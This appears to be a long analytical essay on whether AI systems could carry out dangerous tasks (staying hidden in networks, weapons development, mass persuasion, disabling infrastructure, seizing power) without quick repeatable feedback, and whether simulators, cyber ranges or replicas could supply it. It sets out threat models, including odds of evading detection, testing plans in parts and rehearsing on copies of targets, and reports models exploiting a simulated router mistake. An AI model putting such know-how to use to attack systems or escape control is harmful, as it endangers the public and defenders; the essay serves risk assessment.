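Opponents can also change the task after each attempt. A thief who tries all thousand combinations of a three-digit lock is certain to open it if the combination stays the same. If the owner picks a new combination after every wrong guess, a thousand guesses have a 63% chance. If she also adds a digit after every hundred wrong guesses, the thief's chance never gets above about 10.5%, even with unlimited time. So a defender can keep the overall chance low without making the first attempt hopeless, as long as later attempts become harder quickly enough.

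### How five dangerous tasks compare

The table applies these conditions to five tasks, with the search for memory errors as a comparison. The entries are judgements about each task as a whole, for a searcher with no simulator or replica, and people could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Task | Objective | Fast | Many trials at once | Low noise | Graded | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
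| Finding memory errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Staying undetected in a live network | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Developing biological or chemical weapons | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Mass persuasion | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling infrastructure | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Seizing power | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

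Memory errors are rated "partly" for graded feedback because a program either crashes or doesn't, although a fuzzer can treat newly reached code as a sign of progress.

### Staying undetected in a live network

Heelan names several parts of an intrusion where nobody can complete the search in advance: breaking in with an exploit, moving from one computer to another, keeping access, and copying data out. One wrong action can get the intruder thrown out of the network and may expose the whole operation.

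Whether defenders have noticed an intruder in their network is an objective fact, but the intruder may not learn it for weeks. Defenders sometimes watch quietly before they act, so silence is only weak evidence that an action was safe. Silence also doesn't show how close an action came to raising an alarm, so the intruder can't use it to compare actions that drew no response. Copies of a model could work in several networks at the same time, but within one network a mistake by any copy could expose the rest.

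This task also differs from the searches in earlier sections because the intruder needs every action to go unnoticed, whereas a search for vulnerabilities needs only one success. If each action has a 1% chance of being noticed, the intruder has only a 13% chance of completing 200 actions unnoticed. With a 0.1% chance per action, this rises to 82%. Sampling many times does little to improve these odds unless the intruder can test the actions beforehand.

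Heelan says his experiments tell him less about these tasks, but he would find it odd if models that can automate programming and system administration could not do them. He suggests watching the work of site reliability engineers, who keep a company's live computer systems running. They face a similar problem, because a single wrong command can destroy a database that customers depend on. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated this work, though later models may be more reliable. If companies succeed in selling agents that do it with general-purpose models, he thinks it more likely that the same models could also do an intruder's work.

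### Developing biological and chemical weapons

For these weapons, the results that matter come only from physical work. Laboratory measurements can be objective and graded, but they do not establish that a weapon would work as intended, and a full trial would be an attack or would risk discovery. The developers would have to rely on indirect measurements, which can mislead them. A failed experiment can also mislead them, because a wrong idea can look the same as poor execution.

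Extra copies of a model don't add laboratory capacity. If a laboratory can test ten candidates a week, it can test 520 a year, whether one copy proposes them or a million do. The extra copies can only help choose which 520 to test, and to do that they need a quicker check that is reliable enough to be useful.

A model that knows a subject may still have no quick, repeatable test for its work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which success at answering questions about a field did not reliably carry over to competence in the laboratory. The review also says that automated laboratories handle parts of the cycle of designing, making and testing, but only within limited apparatus, and that they depend on far more than a language model.

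Progress is possible even when physical tests are slow. In the aptamer experiment, the success rate for another protein, thrombin, rose from zero to 26.0% and then to 42.1% in three rounds. But the problem in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* was harmless, and the laboratory could test about 1,000 candidates per round. The paper notes that making and testing biological molecules is generally slow and expensive. Weapons developers would also have to work in secret. No opponent sees each of their failures, but their search is only partly offline because failures use up materials, can injure the people doing the work, and may draw attention to them.

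### Mass persuasion

Persuasion is the easiest of the five tasks to test. A bad message has almost no consequences, and a searcher can try messages in private on thousands of paid volunteers at once and get a graded result within minutes.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this kind of feedback to improve political arguments. British adults rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a language model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n with a trained scorer, and it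 doesn't require changing the persuading model's weights.

Selecting replies made two open Llama models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. The smaller one improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o without selection. The average gain for leading commercial models was only 0.6 points. The researchers suspect that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the scorer less to choose from. A simple instruction to use facts and evidence, which requires no scorer, added 2.3 points over a basic prompt, as much as selection added to the Llama models.

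With the Llama models, the scorer also reduced the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points, because it ranked replies by their predicted effect on opinion rather than by accuracy.

Campaigns usually want votes or lasting changes of opinion, which are much harder to measure. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people again five to ten months after they had talked to an AI system or a person. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The quick test greatly overstated the lasting change but ranked the two kinds of persuader correctly. A searcher who only needs to choose the better message can still use such a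 test, as long as the ranking holds.

Effects on votes are even harder to test. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects a 2024 study of advertisements that American campaigns had tested in surveys. For one set of 2020 races, it estimates an average effect on vote choice of 1.51 percentage points in the surveys and a corresponding effect of about 0.015 points in a real campaign, a hundred times smaller. By the formula above, detecting an effect that small in an evenly divided electorate would take about 178 million people in each group. A campaign therefore has to choose advertisements by survey and hope that their ranking holds in the election.

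Choosing the best advertisement may still be worthwhile. The advertisements' true effects varied by about half the average effect, so with perfect measurement the best of ten should be around three quarters more effective than a typical one. But if the typical effect is tiny, the best one's effect will be tiny too. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of voters in general elections. Those experiments tested conventional campaigning, not long conversations with an AI system, so they don't settle how well such conversations would work. They do show that an effect easily measured in a survey may barely change how people vote.

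### Disabling infrastructure and seizing power

Disabling infrastructure, such as a power or water supply, has an objective result because the supply either continues or stops, and engineers can measure how many customers lose it and for how long. But there is nothing to measure until something fails, so an attacker learns little about what went wrong from an attempt with no visible effect. A brief interruption shows up within minutes, but an attacker who wants a lasting one has to wait to see whether repairs succeed.

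The search also takes place on a live system. Operators investigate an incident and change the system, so the next attempt meets a different target. Simultaneous attempts on one system are not independent trials either, because the first to be noticed puts the operators on guard against the others. An attacker may be able to look for software flaws offline, but only a real attempt shows how equipment, operators and repair crews respond together.

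Seizing power, meaning taking control of a country against the will of its government and people, is the furthest from offering the quick, repeatable test that a search needs. People may agree that an attempt completely succeeded or completely failed, but in other cases they can dispute for months who is really in control. Nobody can run a hundred attempts in the same country at once, and opponents react immediately to any attempt. Failure usually ends in arrest or, for an AI system, in its developers shutting it down.

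Progress is hard to grade because people whose support would decide the outcome have reasons to hide what they intend to do. Other people's past attempts provide some evidence, but they are few, took place in very different circumstances, and depended partly on luck. Copies of a model could write a million plans for such an attempt, but they would have no results to help them choose among the plans.

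### Ways around a missing test

An attacker who doesn't care which target she hits can fail often and still succeed. In the model of live search, if each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of ending the search, she has a 9% chance of success on one target. With 32 targets of the same kind, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. Having many targets helps a criminal who wants money from any company, but not someone who needs to get into one particular network or seize power in a given country, since each of those is a single target. It also helps less if victims warn each other.

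An attacker can also test a plan in parts. If a plan has ten parts that each work half the time, and all ten have to work, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If the attacker can test and improve nine of the parts offline until each works 99% of the time, the plan's chance rises to 46%, even though nobody has ever tried the whole plan. Heelan's division of hacking into offline and live work is an example, since the attacker has the exploit ready before the intrusion begins. Kim says more generally in *Rethinking Verifiability* that parts of a problem may have their own tests, and that an agent could create such tests while it works.

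I think this is the most serious objection to any reassurance from the table. Its weakness is that the parts nobody can test in advance tend to be the ones that depend on opponents, and the plan can't be more reliable than those parts. Parts that work separately may also fail when combined.

Prior knowledge can make a search unnecessary. Engineers, for example, know enough to get a bridge right the first time. In the 2026 persuasion study, commercial language models with no practice on the task beyond what their developers had given them changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The models' prompt used a strategy that earlier experiments had found to work best, so some of that knowledge came from other people's trials. If a model already has a good chance of succeeding at a task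 on its first attempt, the lack of a quick, repeatable test offers little protection.

### Poor feedback limits learners too

The lack of a good test hinders learning as well as search, so a learning model would not necessarily succeed at the tasks where a frozen one would fail. Wei proposed his conditions for training rather than search. He argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, because the network can then make many informative updates. When results are delayed or noisy, or only one attempt is possible, a learner also gets less useful feedback.

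A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, so twelve monthly results carry at most 12 bits, enough to pick out one possibility from 4,096. This limit applies whether the system updates its weights or writes notes. If an attempt has only a 1% chance of succeeding, its result carries less than a tenth of a bit on average, because the searcher could already predict that it would probably fail.

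Human persuaders also had trouble learning from such feedback. In the 2026 study, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, changed opinions by 6.9 points. Members of the public selected through a tournament changed opinions by 7.2 points after practising in about 13 conversations. Fundraising experience may not carry over to typed arguments about politics, so this is an imperfect test of practice.

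Hackenburg and colleagues also coached 43 of the elite debaters for about eight hours. The debaters saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI system would have written in their place. They went on to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Limiting the AI system to the debaters' speed and message length eliminated its advantage over them. So at least in this setting, the AI system won mainly by supplying more information faster, and a few hours of learning made little difference.

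Learning can still help when each result reveals little, if there are very many results. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write advertisements. They used a large collection of comparisons showing which versions of past advertisements had attracted more clicks, though each comparison reveals little about what makes people click. They used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had the new model got a click rate 6.7% higher than those whose model had only learned to imitate good examples.

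The trial did not include an untrained writer whose drafts went through a click predictor, so it can't show that the lessons had to be in the writer's weights. In the 2025 persuasion study, they apparently didn't have to be, since training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations gave no significant gain, while using a trained scorer to choose their replies did. But training had changed the scorer's weights, so that system was not entirely frozen.

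Learning would help more when trials are few but each gives detailed results. If an experiment fails at two laboratories, the one that works out why will choose a better next experiment. A frozen model can also read the measurements and write down what it infers, so the advantage of weight updates depends on how much of the lesson can be recorded in notes. If Byrnes is right, notes will be enough when the explanation uses familiar ideas but not when it requires new ones.

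A learner can also practise on tasks that have good tests and apply the skill to one that doesn't, as a surgeon does before first operating alone. This works only if the practice tasks resemble the real one. A system can also learn during a single attempt if the attempt lasts long enough. An intruder who spends months in a network can adapt to how its defenders behave, but a person whose plan fails within an hour has no later step to improve.

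## Can simulators and replicas supply the missing test?

An attacker who can't practise on the real target may be able to build a simulator or replica and practise on that. She has many copies of a model try out plans on it, then uses only the best plan on the real target. A failed trial uses some computing time but alerts nobody, and she can reset the simulator or replica and try again. If it behaved exactly like the target, even a task that allows only one real attempt could have a quick, repeatable test.

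The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) reported that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear complex. The Hindu's reprint, *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), cites unnamed experts who said Israel had run centrifuges there that were virtually identical to Iran's. The worm apparently disabled about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. Middlebury's *CNS Expert Cited by NY Times, Others on Israel-Iran Nuclear Rivalry* notes that no government had officially confirmed the operation, so the rehearsal is credibly reported but not established.

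### Copies of public programs

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. Anyone can download a contract's code and balances and make a nearly perfect copy of it. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used such copies to test ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025.

For each contract, the software copied the blockchain as it stood at a particular moment and ran the copy on a private machine. An agent received the contract's code, a million units of simulated currency, and an hour to write a program that would take money out of the contract. It could test each draft on the copy and revise it. The final program passed if it left the agent at least 0.1 units richer.

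With eight attempts per contract, the models together robbed 207 of the 405, for simulated proceeds of $550 million. Their training data may have described some of the real thefts, so the researchers separately examined the contracts robbed after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 56% of these, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts provided 92% of that sum, so it depends mostly on how much money those two held. Extra attempts added less for the newest models than for models from a year earlier.

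The researchers then had GPT-5 make one attempt at each of 2,849 recent contracts that had no known flaws, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws worth $3,694 in simulation, and the whole search cost $3,476, for a simulated profit of about $200. The researchers never tried the exploits on a live blockchain, but four days after the search a real attacker used one of the same flaws and took about $1,000. That flaw had been worth about $1,200 in the simulation, judging by the total for the two. This is only one case, and the money in the contract could have changed in four days, but the simulated value was evidently close to the real one.

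Even a copy this good soon goes out of date. The other flaw was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when people had more money in the markets for that token. The copy also has no other people in it. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money, an anonymous outsider rescued it first and returned it to its owners.

### Practice networks

A company's internal network isn't public, and its staff may notice an intruder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how well models can attack them. The ranges show how far models get when they can fail freely and what simulated networks tend to leave out, but they don't reproduce any particular company's network.

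One range, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over. The network has four subnetworks and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. The results for The Last Ones come from AISI's April evaluation and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The results for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

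| Range | Model | Runs that solved the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
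| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Models did better with longer attempts. Each run on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. On a separate set of hacking tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% only with a larger token budget, and that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. During these runs, the agents formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. So a trained model can find out a lot about an unfamiliar network within one session, at least when its experiments carry no risk.

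Setting off an alarm would carry a risk in a real network, but The Last Ones has no defenders and doesn't penalize a model for it. Zero Energy adds automatic protection on individual computers, but no person or AI system responds to its alerts. AISI also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the network has no real users or cloud services. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that Zero Energy may be better secured than many real networks, so in that respect it could be harder to attack.

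In September 2026, the testing company Irregular separately measured evasion, meaning how well a model avoids detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports evasion scores of 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two organisations used different tests, but together their results suggest that models can get much better at attacking an undefended copy without getting better at staying hidden. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests.

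### Computed predictions in chemistry and biology

Nobody can copy a molecule's surroundings as exactly as they can copy a smart contract, so researchers use programs that predict how a molecule will behave. The accuracy of these programs depends on the question. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins to within about the width of an atom. But a protein's shape is not enough to predict how well it will do a particular job. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, compares predictions with more than 200 sets of laboratory measurements on protein variants. By 2025, the best general predictors that had not seen these measurements had an average correlation with them of about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

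If predictions and true quality both follow bell curves, a searcher who picks the candidate with the highest prediction gets, on average,

true gain = r × (gain with a perfect test)

where r is the correlation between prediction and truth. The best of 10,000 candidates is about 3.9 standard deviations above average. With r = 0.5, the candidate with the best prediction is only about 1.9 above average. That is a real gain, but fewer than 50 candidates with a perfect test would give more. The formula also assumes that the predictor is as good for unusual candidates as for ordinary ones. Predictors are usually least reliable for candidates unlike any in their training data, and a large search tends to favour those.

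### Language models as survey respondents

A searcher could also ask a language model to answer as a voter would and use its answers to choose between messages. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on predicting the results of 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and the correlation was just as high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended.

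That figure covers experiments on many topics. Someone choosing between a hundred versions of one message has to detect much smaller differences, so the correlation will probably be lower. The experiments also measured survey answers, which can differ greatly from votes.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had less success in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* They asked ChatGPT to answer as thousands of different Americans and compared its answers with a real election survey. The averages were close, but the simulated people's answers varied too little. When they estimated how opinions depended on traits such as age and party, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real people, and about a third of these pointed in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later. A campaign that used such answers to choose a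 message for each group could therefore make many wrong choices.

Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. A scorer trained on real reactions, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built, seems a safer guide, but theirs took tens of thousands of real conversations to train.

### Faster experiments on the real thing

Automation can also speed up the real test, which avoids the problem of an inaccurate copy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory that the company set up with the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed experiments, robots ran them and measured the results, and the model used the results to design more. The aim was to lower the cost of making a harmless glowing protein, a standard test case, outside living cells.

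According to R&D World, the laboratory ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. SynBioBeta reports that the ingredients for a gram of protein cost $422, down from the previous record of $698. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that each litre also yielded 27% more protein.

These are measured results, but the two companies were reporting on their own system. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. A glowing protein is unusually easy to measure because a machine can read its brightness. Most of what biologists want to know about a substance, especially its effects on a person over several months, has no such signal.

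Robots can prepare hundreds of mixtures at once, but they don't shorten a reaction that takes a day, so they add experiments to each round more easily than they add rounds. A company that runs a robotic laboratory can also check what its customers ask it to make, which is an obstacle for someone who needs secrecy.

### How small errors accumulate

A copy can be nearly right at every step and still mislead a searcher about a long plan. Suppose that, whatever the situation and whatever the searcher does next, the copy and the real target behave identically with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The chance that they stay identical for H steps is then at least (1 − ε)^H. The plan's chance of success can differ between the copy and reality only when they part ways at some point, so

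|success rate in the copy − success rate in reality| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in the theory of reinforcement learning. The table gives the largest possible difference.

| Error per step (ε) | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | 100% |

Suppose a plan with 200 steps works 95% of the time in the copy. If the copy's error is 0.1% per step, the plan works at least 77% of the time in reality. If the error is 1% per step, that guarantee falls to about 8%. A copied blockchain should have a very small error because it runs the same code, so an exploit that works on the copy should usually work on the live blockchain, as long as nothing relevant has changed since the copy was made.

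The bound describes the worst case, in which every difference ruins the plan. An agent that notices something unexpected can often adapt, so the real loss may be much smaller. But the bound holds only if the error is small in every situation the plan might lead to, and a simulator's builders can usually check it only against ordinary behaviour. A search that tries thousands of strange plans will reach situations they never checked, and it will favour false passes, meaning plans that do well there because of a mistake in the simulator.

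This happened in Zero Energy. AISI intended the models to break into the outer computers before reaching the internal ones. A mistake in the simulated router's settings let them skip that stage by faking connections that seemed to come from inside, Zorz reports. A plan that began this way would fail at the first step on a network with a correctly configured router. Mathur notes that AISI will correct the mistake in future versions.

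Robotics researchers have struggled with the same problem for decades and call it the reality gap. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved control programs for a small wheeled robot in simulation, then ran them on the real robot. The programs transferred well when the simulator's random noise matched that of the real sensors and motors. They did worse when the simulator had no noise or twice the realistic amount, because evolution had adapted them to conditions the real robot never met.

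### Varying the simulator and checking the finalists

One remedy is to change the simulator at random during the search, so that a plan can't succeed by relying on one version's mistakes. In 2018 OpenAI researchers trained a network in simulation to control a robot hand that turned a block to a requested position. They varied the block's size and weight, the friction and many other properties. On the real hand, the network typically managed 13 turns in a row before failing, while a network trained without any of this variation typically managed none. The variation increased the simulated practice needed for training from three years to about 100.

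This experiment updated the network's weights, but a frozen search can use the same idea by testing each plan in several versions of the simulator. Suppose there are five versions, each with a 20% chance of containing a mistake that a bad plan needs in order to pass. If the versions are independent, the plan passes in all five only about once in 3,000 times. But if every version contains the mistake, because nobody knew to vary that part, the plan passes every time.

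Another remedy is to use the simulator only to choose which candidates to test in reality. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 candidates accurately and a predictor with r = 0.5 can score 10,000.

| Method | Expected quality of the winner, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Predictor chooses one of the 10,000 | 1.9 |
| Laboratory tests 100 chosen at random | 2.5 |
| Predictor chooses 100 of the 10,000, and the laboratory tests those | 3.5 |
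| Perfect test of all 10,000 | 3.9 |

So a mediocre predictor and a modest laboratory together can do almost as well as a perfect test of every candidate. This makes the poor quality of predictors less reassuring on its own. But the searcher needs real tests it can repeat, and the calculation assumes that the predictor's errors are random rather than flaws that a search can exploit.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), by Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues, gives a physical example. They used a simulator to build an archive of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, then damaged the real robot in ways the simulator had never modelled. The robot tried a few of these gaits, using each result to choose the next, and usually found a way to keep walking within two minutes. It adapted quickly because it needed only a few real trials to choose from the archive. But the robot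 could stumble several times and keep searching, while an intruder in a defended network might not get a second try.

### What building the copy requires

An American expert told Broad and colleagues, "To check out the worm, you have to know the machines." Israel reportedly had such machines. Anyone can download this information for free for a public blockchain. Most other targets are private, so an attacker has to find out how they work before copying them.

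AISI's made-up network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run. That network only had to be realistic, whereas an attacker's copy has to match a particular target. If 20 details of the target matter and she has a 90% chance of guessing each correctly, she gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. She could build several versions and look for a plan that works in all of them, but there may not be one.

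An attacker can copy some parts of a target because they are products anyone can buy. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that one attacker's AI agents tested malicious software against commercial security products before the attacker used the results in a real crime. It is harder to copy how an organisation sets up these products and how its staff respond to their alerts.

The owner of a system doesn't have this problem. AISI let several models search for flaws in a test version of its own computer system, with the same defences as the live one. Every model found something worth fixing. Defenders can therefore search a more accurate copy than most attackers can, if they build one.

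An outsider may have to explore the target itself to learn what to copy, and she can't rehearse that exploration. The intruder in the earlier example has a 13% chance of completing 200 actions unnoticed, because each carries a 1% risk of detection. If she first takes 100 equally risky actions to gather information for a copy, she has a 37% chance of remaining unnoticed during that stage. If rehearsal then cuts the risk of the remaining 200 actions to 0.1% each, her overall chance is 30%, more than double what it was without rehearsal. She still fails most of the time, mainly because of the exploration.

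Opponents are the hardest part to copy. A second model could play the security team or the officials who would resist a seizure of power. A program can learn Hex by playing against itself because the rules fully determine what an opponent can do and who has won, but no such rules determine what a general or a power company's engineers will do in a crisis. To check a simulated opponent, the searcher would need records of how these people behaved in similar situations, and few or no such records exist for the rarest and most serious events.

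A frozen system can also store what it learns by building a copy of its target. It adds each fact about the target to the simulator, and later searches can use that fact without any weight update. This works as long as the model understands what it observes well enough to reproduce it. That may not be difficult if the target consists of familiar products in an unfamiliar arrangement. If the target works on principles the model has not encountered, the model first has to learn them on the spot, so Steven Byrnes's objection to frozen models also applies to building the simulator.
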